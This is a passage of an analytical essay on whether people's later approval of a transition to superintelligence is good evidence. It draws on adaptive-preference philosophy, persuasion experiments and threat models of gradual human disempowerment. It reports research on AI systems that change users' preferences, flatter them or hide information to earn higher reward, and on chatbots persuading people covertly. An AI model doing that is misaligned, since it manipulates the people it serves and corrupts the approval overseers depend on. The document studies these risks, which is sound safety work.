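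If adaptation discredits what disabled people say about their lives, it may also discredit what everyone else says, because other people seem to adapt too. Marsh observes that people are not clearly much happier than they were a hundred years ago, although they live longer and have more wealth and freedom. Most people also stay optimistic about their lives despite illness and the certainty of death. A public that refused superintelligence before the transition because life was already good would therefore be relying on a judgement open to the same doubt.

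Marsh's hardest case is a hermit who has neither the capacity nor the desire to enjoy relationships with other people, and who says this is just a way of being different. Many people who trust disabled people's testimony would resist his, but Marsh has not heard an argument that makes him confident in rejecting it. Similarly, a later public might prefer machines to human company and report that it was perfectly happy. The earlier public would find that report hard to believe, and would have almost as much trouble explaining its doubts.

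The charge of injustice is weaker against people who doubt the later public's approval. Disabled people are a minority, and others have long presumed to tell them what their lives are worth. The later public would be everyone, and the companies that built superintelligence would benefit if others trusted that approval. The review of *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* adds that never attributing people's contentment to adaptation is harmful too. Oppressed people who do not recognise their own mistreatment may get no redress, because others notice only that nobody is complaining.

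### Adaptive preferences that are good for people

An adaptive preference may still be sensible. A pianist who injures her hand may lose the wish to perform and come to love teaching. She never decided to change, but it would be odd to call her irrational, or to tell her that she does not really love teaching. Elster starts the chapter in his book *Sour grapes* (2016 online edition) by quoting the French poet La Fontaine's version of the fable. La Fontaine takes the fox's side, and ends by asking whether the fox did not do better than to complain.

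Philosophers who defend adaptive preferences would let the person herself separate the good ones from the bad. They argue that if she thinks about how her preference changed and endorses the preference, she has as much reason to act on it as on any other. This seems right for the pianist, who still has most of her old values and can use them to judge the change. This test would help much less if the transition had altered the values people use when they reflect.

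The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo holds that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person's earlier self and good for her later one, because a transformative experience can change what is good for her. Suppose people who once cared deeply about governing themselves now mainly want capable systems to look after them. Being looked after may be good for them now, and it could be cruel to withdraw it for the sake of values they no longer hold. But it would not have been good for them before, and they would have had reason to avoid becoming people who wanted it.

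If Terlazzo is right, someone can oppose the transition without showing that the later public is deluded. She can accept that people are doing well by their present values and still maintain that the change was a loss to the people they used to be. Defenders of the transition also cannot cite the later public's happiness as proof that the earlier public had nothing to lose.

### Judging a preference by what it is for

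Elster judges a preference by how it arose, while Nussbaum and the philosopher Serene Khader also consider what the preference is for. Ingrid Robeyns compares the three in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Nussbaum has a list of capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be. She counts a preference as adaptive if injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed it so that the person does not want something on the list.

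Khader's definition has three conditions. The preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she must have formed it in circumstances that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we must think she would not have formed it in better ones. Suppose the later public is healthy, safe and content but no longer cares about self-government. The three accounts would treat this preference differently.

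| Account | Is the later public's preference adaptive? |
|---|---|
| Elster | Yes, if people stopped caring, without meaning to, because self-government was no longer available |
| Nussbaum | Yes, if self-government is on the list and people stopped wanting it through injustice, oppression, ignorance or habit |
| Khader | Probably not, because people formed the preference in conditions that met their basic needs |

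Khader keeps her definition of flourishing vague and basic because people from different cultures agree more about the basics. This suits her subject, which is severe deprivation. But superintelligence might provide food, health and safety for everybody, and almost any comfortable society would then meet her definition, even one where people had no say in how it was run. A critic could avoid this by counting political freedom as part of basic flourishing, but then the two publics might disagree about what is basic.

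Nussbaum's longer list would catch more cases, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. Robeyns warns that adaptation can affect even a democratic choice of items, because people who have learned to expect little may leave out things they could have. The public might leave out a much longer life before the transition, having never thought it possible, and self-government afterward, if people no longer believed they could have it.

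People can also mistake a lack of options for a change in wants. Nussbaum describes women who, after a consciousness-raising programme, became far more discontented and began asking their local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme may have changed what they wanted, as industrialisation did in Elster's example. Or they may have wanted clean water all along and only learned that they could demand it.

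Khader warns outsiders against mistaking people's limited options for facts about their psychology. Robeyns reports that Khader adds that outsiders may also misread the trade-offs people make, or fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture. A pollster could easily make these mistakes after the transition. A man who tells her he supports superintelligence because the hospitals would close without it may not have adapted at all, and may still think the old world was better. The public before the transition would be more likely to misjudge unfamiliar lives, when trying to imagine the people who live after it.

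How often people adapt is uncertain. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study of Britons born in 1970. The analysis found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark concluded in 2009 that research in development studies gave the adaptation argument only limited support. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that the later public's approval would be mostly adaptation or mostly learning.

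Khader advises anyone who suspects adaptation to discuss it with the people concerned, find out how the preference affects their lives, and look with them for a way to change things if it is doing harm. The earlier public cannot have that discussion with people not yet born, but it could leave a record of its rankings and reasons. The later public could then see which concerns it no longer shared, and people who had lived through the transition could try to explain when and why they had dropped them.

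## Can AI systems shape the approval they later receive?

Moving to the city may change what Sen's farm labourer wants, but nobody designed the city to make him like it. Developers do design AI systems to please people. They commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting them to produce more answers like the preferred one. A system can score well under this training either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

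Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in 2019 that any system optimised simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to influence those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, restates the argument. Changing the user can raise the system's score just as better service can, so the system may do this even if it has no desire for power.

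In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant learned during training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement does, so it reassures her until she is happy eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

### A reward that the system can change

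The usual mathematical model of such a system is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is normally fixed, which assumes that people's preferences don't change.

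Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action now affects both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues model the chance that the world moves from state s to s′, and the person from state θ to θ′, when the system takes action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can earn different rewards depending on the person's state. They call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

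In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his old outlook. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. The score for ten showings then depends on whether Bob judges them with his original outlook or as a conspiracy theorist.

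| Whose preferences score the steps | Ten showings | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |

If Bob's preferences at each step count, converting him breaks even at two showings and is worthwhile at three. If his final preferences count, which in effect makes ratification the scoring rule, one showing is enough. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on people's retrospective judgements resembles this second rule, and suggest this may explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them.

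They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can never return to the first. If the average score after the change can be higher than any average without it, a system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will cause the change, as long as it plans far enough ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that life scores 7 points a year by the old values and 9 by the new ones, and that the change itself subtracts 100 points once. Over T years, changing the person gives the higher total if 9T − 100 is greater than 7T, which is true when T is above 50.

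Making the system plan less far ahead would remove that incentive but can create others. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead would avoid because clickbait erodes users' trust.

The mathematics also cannot show whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same structure can describe an influence that seems desirable. For instance, a reluctant pupil might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones, and her scores would look just like Bob's.

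### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that designers might give a system when people's preferences can change.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It favours turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores all her earlier objections |
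| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock her into her old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | It allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
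| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | It often permits only inaction |

The initial-reward objective corresponds to letting the earlier public decide. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the system keeps him one, and turns him back into one if he recovers. Serving people's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one and finds he dislikes it, then keeps encouraging him because only his old ambition counts. An AI system that carried out today's public wishes could similarly produce citizens who hated the result.

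ParetoUD lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. If several policies pass, it picks one that no other policy beats under some sets of preferences without doing worse under others. This is stricter than requiring approval from both the earlier and the later public, because it also counts preferences that nobody ends up holding. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues remark that if only inaction passes, designers may need to reconsider whether to build the system.

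They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, even assuming, generously, that designers know exactly what people prefer and how their preferences will change. They think the model could be extended to the combined preferences of a group, such as the public. But several of the objectives compare people with how they would have developed without the system. Researchers might estimate this for one chatbot user by studying people who don't use the chatbot. They couldn't do the same after superintelligence had remade the whole economy, because it would have affected everyone.

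### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences change too much to be the target for a general-purpose AI system. It proposes holding each system to standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and says everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A doctor likewise has to meet professional standards however pleased her patients are. This would remove the direct reward for pleasing people, but the agreement is itself a form of approval. If people renegotiated the standards in twenty years, their time with the assistants could have shaped what they would agree to.

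Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' model but object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They regard some influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they want to govern it. A system would try to improve people's well-being within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set people's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values against each other.
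- **Reflective endorsement:** people should endorse what happened when they look back.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not shift people's preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not add to the factual errors behind people's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement by the preferences people have at the end, so on its own this constraint has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. The protection has to come mainly from the others, especially bounded influence, which they define with two limits:

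Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Here Δ(t) is the distance at time t between people's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some comparison policy. B limits the total distance, and δ limits the distance at each step. Because the distances add up, even a small permanent shift eventually exceeds any fixed B. If B is 1 and the shift adds 0.05 a year, the total reaches the limit in twenty years. Over a long enough period, the rule taken strictly would therefore forbid every lasting change in people's values, including good ones.

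Kanwal and Tran do not specify the budget, the distance measure or the comparison policy. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. Epistemic integrity looks more promising for a public, because people before and after the transition could agree that factual errors are bad even if they ranked their values differently.

### Experiments on persuasion

These models show that changing people could be advantageous, but not that AI systems are able to do it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of that ability. It reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the language models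 moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. An instruction to give facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than one point more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. If this pattern holds, a system's persuasiveness depends a good deal on what its developers train it for.

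These effects faded at different rates. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a steeper decline. The AI moved opinion by 12.9 points and human persuaders moved it by 7.3, but only 1.9 and 0.4 points remained when researchers contacted the participants again.

Participants in such studies agree to discuss a topic that the researchers choose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

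This covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). A single openly persuasive conversation moved people who had previously used the ordinary chatbot by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

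The subject seldom came up, although Velez and colleagues had chosen it for its links to everyday topics such as jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw it. If covert persuasion had no effect on those people, the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group implies an effect of about 0.057 (0.034 ÷ 0.6) on the rest. That is only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference. The people who saw the argument usually saw only a few brief mentions of it.

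This result is reassuring about a company that wants to slip one policy into people's chats, but less so about approval of superintelligence, because that subject could come up whenever someone asked for help with work, health or a vote. A system that decides what people see can also influence them without a conversation. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed.

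### Influence that people do not notice

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, two experiments from 2026 with 2,582 people found the same pattern. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

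*Deflecting the Value Compass* summarizes the later experiments as finding that most participants did not notice the influence and that warning them did not help. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence works. People who write with such an assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen. They may judge each suggestion carefully and still never think of an objection that the assistant leaves out.

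Some warnings do make AI systems less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct mistaken economic beliefs held by 2,144 Americans. Telling people that the model was biased against their own party reduced the correction's effect by 28 per cent. This suggests that distrust can protect people from manipulation, but here it made them resist accurate information. A later public that distrusted its AI systems might be harder to manipulate and also slower to learn that its fears were mistaken.

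An AI system can also change people's values without arguing for anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, 200 US adults advised strangers on personal dilemmas. Some first talked a dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Others read fixed, AI-written text. Those who had a conversation then ranked personal aims higher relative to obligations to others than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. But all three systems moved people in nearly the same direction, and shifts in the same direction do not cancel out when people vote.

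*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports the longer-lasting shift, but its study was much smaller. Its 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot then tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. Two weeks later, the high ratings of the 47 who returned had fallen from about 7.5 to 6.8 on average. Among the 26 whom the chatbot had pushed to judge more harshly, the low ratings had risen from 3.2 to 4.7.

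Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice, even without a chat in between. The researchers report extra analyses that rule this out, but a result this striking needs to be repeated with more people. The chats also had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the same acts, so they may have changed people's verdicts on particular cases more than the values behind those verdicts.

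Most of these experiments measured opinions about politics or morals. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to measuring approval of AI itself. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and reported whether they would choose AI or a person in various situations. According to the paper's full title, AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. A similar shift during a transition to superintelligence could lead people to approve of the transition, though it would involve far more than a month of short chats.

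None of these experiments tracked how people ranked their values over a period of months. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies often measure attitude change only once, at the end. Its dataset covers several rounds of persuasive conversations so that researchers can study how people's views develop over time.

### How much people's answers vary anyway

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life a transplant would give them, their past violent crimes and their number of dependent children. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

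When people faced the same comparison more than once, they changed their answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often when the considerations conflicted than when nearly all of them favoured one patient. The considerations would also conflict in a decision to accept superintelligence, since it might improve people's health but take away their self-government.

Some people also changed how they decided, relying more over the sessions on the factor they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and they conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

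A different answer is therefore not enough to show that AI has changed someone's values. In a randomised experiment, ordinary instability affects both groups, so a large enough difference between their averages can still reveal influence. After the transition, there would be no second group, because everybody would have lived through it. Researchers could reduce the problem by questioning the same people several times before the transition to see how often they change their minds anyway. Without that baseline, researchers using Elster's test for reversed preferences could mistake ordinary wavering for adaptation.

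### Manipulation, optimisation and good reasons

Suppose most people approve of superintelligence ten years after the transition, and AI systems helped bring about that approval. Its strength as evidence that the transition went well depends on whether people would have approved even if it had gone badly.

If a company secretly instructed its AI systems to make people fond of superintelligence, the systems would probably do so. This would be manipulation, and it would undermine people's later approval because the company had chosen the verdict in advance. It differs from the adaptation Elster describes, in which people come to terms with their circumstances without anyone arranging it.

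Optimisation can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had chatbots send the most promising of at least twelve candidates. For open-source chatbots, this added 2.3 points to their persuasive effect and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product.

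An AI system can influence people even without any aim to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched. Interacting with the algorithm made their own judgements more biased.

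Unintended influence may be less blameworthy than manipulation, but it can damage the evidence just as much. In the invented figures used earlier, the later public would approve of 95 per cent of good transitions and 90 per cent of bad ones. If optimisation raised approval of bad transitions to 95 per cent, approval would no longer be evidence that a transition was good, and it could hardly make the transition legitimate. Developers might also find unintended influence harder to detect than manipulation, since there would be no secret instruction to discover.

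Persuasion with good reasons is different. If a system correctly points out that cancer deaths have halved, people who approve of the transition for that reason have learned something. It doesn't matter that the system or its owner benefits, because an honest system could not have used the argument if it were false.

The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study persuaded people largely by giving them information, and 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. But the researchers told each model which side to argue, and the issues were politically balanced. The chatbot in Hong Kong likewise made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. A persuader that can argue well for either side may teach people true things, but its success is little evidence of which side is right. The later public would benefit from hearing an equally capable system argue that the transition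 was a mistake, but the builders would have little incentive to provide one.

### From short experiments to a lasting transition

Effects that mostly fade within weeks may seem too weak to matter over generations. But they fade after the conversations stop, and after the transition the conversations would continue. Suppose someone talks to a persuasive system once a month, each conversation moves her 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift remains when the next one starts. After the second conversation she has moved 14 points, and after the third 15.6. The total approaches:

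10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

If only 14 per cent remained each time, the total would approach 11.6. On this calculation, repetition maintains the shift but does not increase it without limit. This assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which is uncertain. Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up over eight weeks, though their covert version had very little effect to begin with.

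This influence would also be reversible in principle. If people stopped talking to the systems for several months, most of the shift would disappear, and they could judge the transition again without that influence. Stopping might be impractical for a society that depended on superintelligence for its food and medicine.

Lasting changes in values probably depend more on how people live than on a ten-minute conversation. East Germans, who had lived under communism, still favoured redistribution more strongly than West Germans 27 years after reunification. Superintelligence might change schools, work and friendship as thoroughly as communism did, while also talking to everyone every day. The experiments measure only the effect of conversation, and only in adults who already had opinions.

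## Can a series of approved steps end where nobody would have agreed to go?

People may never get to decide on the transition to superintelligence as a whole. A country might let AI systems schedule operations in its hospitals one year and draft its regulations a few years later, with most people approving each change at the time. The builders could then point to a record of consent to every step. But someone whose tastes change between steps can approve each one and still end up worse off by her own standards. This cannot happen if her tastes are fixed and consistent, so the record would be good evidence if people's tastes had stayed the same throughout.

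### Swapping down to nothing

Elster shows how this can happen using bundles of two goods, to illustrate a 1971 argument by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. The owner always wants more of whichever good she has less of, and someone offers her a series of swaps. The last row extends Elster's pattern by one swap.

| Swaps accepted | First good | Second good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |
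| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Each swap gives her half as much again of the scarce good and leaves her a third of the plentiful one. The good that was scarce is then the plentiful one, so the next swap cuts it. Over two swaps, each good changes by a factor of:

3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2

After ten swaps she has 1/32 of what she started with, and after twenty she has less than a thousandth. She approved every swap, but she would now prefer her first bundle even by her latest tastes, because it had more of both goods. Nobody offered her that comparison, since each swap involved only the bundle she had and the next one.

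Elster adds that a very conservative person could make the opposite mistake. If she always protects whatever she has most of, she will reject the same swaps in reverse order, even though they would double her holdings every two steps.

### Judging each step by the tastes of the moment

Economists normally judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares preferences that depend on the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. He thinks such a rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes.

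An earlier paper, von Weizsäcker's *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), sets out the mathematics. One person consumes a basket of goods, x, and a list of numbers, q, describes her tastes. Her tastes change at the rate:

dq/dt = Qx − αq

Qx is the effect of what she consumes now, and αq is the rate at which the effect of earlier consumption fades. If she consumed the same basket forever, her tastes would settle at Qx/α, and she would be fully used to the basket. If α were 0.1 a year, her tastes would take about seven years to move halfway to that point.

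She scores a basket as U(x; q). Von Weizsäcker holds that scores given with different tastes cannot be compared, so he never asks whether she is more satisfied than she used to be. He asks only whether, by the tastes she has at time t, her present basket is at least as good as the ones she had shortly before:

U(x(t); q(t)) ≥ U(x(s); q(t)) for every s shortly before t

An improvement path meets this condition at every moment after the start and ends with a definite gain. Von Weizsäcker assumes as an axiom that people would choose such a path over staying where they are, even knowing their tastes will change along the way.

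His main assumption is that if a person begins fully used to her first basket, no improvement path ever leads her back to it. He also needs some technical assumptions, for instance that more of everything is always better. He then proves that there is a function V, which works like a fixed set of tastes, such that:

V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y

If approved steps can lead from x to y, none can lead back. V also ranks any basket above half of the same basket, so nobody who meets these assumptions could approve all of Elster's swaps.

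### Why a liking for the familiar makes approval count

Von Weizsäcker calls tastes adaptive when people rank a basket of goods higher if they are used to it than if they are used to something else. The 2013 paper proves that, under certain conditions, a series of changes that people prefer at each step never leads back to the start if their tastes are adaptive, and that only adaptive tastes guarantee this.

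People who prefer what they know need a larger improvement before they approve a change. Suppose, for illustration, that they add 2 points to their rating of whatever they already have. They will approve a change only if it is better by more than 2 points, so five approvals mean a total gain of more than 10. If they instead add 2 points to anything new, they may approve a change that loses them almost 2, and five approvals could add up to a loss of almost 10. Elster's traveller, who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London, could approve a move every year and be back in the same city every second year.

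Even people with adaptive tastes can approve a series of steps that ends somewhere they would have refused to go directly. Von Weizsäcker notes that a different position may look worse to a person from where she is now, although it would look better if she were used to it. Suppose that each of five steps adds 3 points, and that people deduct the square of the number of steps they take at once. They approve each single step, because 3 − 1 = 2, and get used to it before the next. They would have refused to take all five steps together, because 15 − 25 = −10.

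Von Weizsäcker would count the five steps as progress, and sometimes that seems right, as when a family slowly learns to enjoy spicier food and loses nothing. But an official who slowly gets used to taking larger bribes could have exactly the same scores. V shows the direction in which steps a person approves can take her, given how her tastes adapt, but it doesn't show whether she was first reluctant out of habit or principle.

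People's preference for the familiar also makes their refusals less informative. Von Weizsäcker infers that democratic majorities tend to vote for the default, which means stagnation. He prefers a market, where entrepreneurs can carry out projects that most people would reject beforehand but approve of afterwards. The builders of superintelligence could cite this argument in their defence, but people can usually do without a new product they dislike, while they would have to live with superintelligence even if they disliked it.

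All this depends on people having adaptive tastes. Von Weizsäcker offers the success of Western society over several centuries as "proof" (the quotation marks are his). This is weak evidence, since people judge that success using tastes that formed over those same centuries. Most of us probably have both adaptive tastes and a taste for novelty. Someone who has eaten the same breakfast for thirty years may still queue overnight for a new phone, and AI products often attract people because they are new.

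### What the model leaves out

The model covers goods that a person can buy with a budget, which leaves out things like a say in how the local hospital is run, because nobody can buy more of that on her own. The model also assumes that what people want in the long run does not depend on the tastes they began with. Von Weizsäcker admits that without this assumption, a consumer may settle on the best option nearby and miss a better one further off. If the assumption fails, a society that adopted AI in its schools before its courts might end up somewhere different from one that did the reverse, even if people in both approved every step.

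In von Weizsäcker's model, each step must improve on the recent past, but it need not be compared with the starting point. He leaves the future out of the comparison because it is open and uncertain. The model makes up for this by assuming that a series of improvements never leads in a circle, but nothing guarantees that this holds for a real public.

Nobody in the model tries to change anyone's tastes. Q and α are fixed, like facts about human nature. If a company's AI systems could alter how consumption shapes tastes, the company could choose a destination first and then make each step towards it feel like an improvement. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a related problem for systems that only give advice. Their influence grows as the user stops second-guessing them, and their own answers affect how soon she stops. A developer may check at launch that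 no single answer can do much harm, but later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do.

When von Weizsäcker extends the model to many people, a path counts as an improvement if everyone's position improves, however unequally. He says accepting this amounts to assuming that people do not envy each other. But people may object to unequal gains for other reasons. If most incomes rose by a tenth while those of the AI companies' owners rose tenfold, everybody would be richer, but the owners could buy far more political influence.

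### Giving up influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing power. Voting and shopping give people some control over institutions. Institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil exports instead of taxes can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did most of the work and policing, any state could be in that position.

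Each step could look sensible when people took it. A company cuts its costs, a ministry decides faster, and a lonely man gets a companion who is never impatient. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of thirty changes raises people's income by 5 per cent and cuts their influence by 5 per cent:

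1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

They end up with more than four times the income and about a fifth of the influence. This differs from Elster's swaps, which leave the owner with less of everything. A person who ranks comfort above self-government could approve of the whole exchange, not only each step. But Kulveit and colleagues think the process could continue to absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs. By then, even those who cared only about comfort would have reason to regret the early steps and little influence left to reverse them.

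Competition can make a record of approvals misleading even if nobody's values change. The directors of a company may think the world would be better if every company kept human managers, but still replace their own with AI because a rival has done so. Their decision shows what they preferred given what others were doing, not that they wanted every company to do the same.

Some evidence suggests that people approve of losing influence in small ways. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, the AI company where two of the four researchers work. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate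 set of conversations that users had rated, users gave approving ratings more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects.

The ratings also varied with whether users noticed what had happened. Approval was above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's words, for instance by sending a message it had written. Some of those who had acted said things like "it wasn't me". People who rate a chatbot may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues argue that small losses can compound, because people who act on distorted values end up in situations that reflect the distortion. They could not test this because they saw separate conversations and could not follow anyone over time.

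Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, doubts much of the larger argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that even if wages disappeared, people would still own capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. He expects that a few people will most likely end up with power, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI systems that reliably serve human interests could be very good. If he is right, people who approve a long series of such steps might be judging well.

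Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people time to notice problems and respond. This assumes they will still see them as problems, and he describes how they might not. In the strongest version of the threat he can construct, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They stop caring about what happens in twenty years, choose assistants that play down the risks, and come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue pointless aims. Evidence that something had gone wrong would be available, but few people would want to look at it.

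*Also very rough response*, by one of the paper's authors, objects that Davidson treats consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely produces them. It cites the British monarchy as an institution that lost its power but kept its forms. Officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but he has little say over them. A commenter answers that the decline was hardly smooth, since Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and later kings gave way peacefully because they knew it. A king who signs away a power under those conditions has approved the step, but his signature shows only that he preferred it to the alternative.

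Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios of gradual decline treat people as onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked revolt, from the Luddites who broke looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. If he is right, there may be no unbroken series of approvals to interpret. Where people had a real chance to resist and did not, their acceptance would count for more as consent, and countries that adopted AI quickly could compare themselves with those that moved slowly.

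Speed also matters. The commentary *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* warns that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years. If α were 0.1 a year, then five years after a sudden and lasting change in how people lived, their tastes would have moved only about 39 per cent of the way. Their approval would still rest largely on their old values, so it would be better evidence that the early steps suited them, but it would also be harder to get. In the five-step example, people who had no time to get used to each step would refuse the third, because their deduction would rise from 4 to 9 for a gain of only 3.

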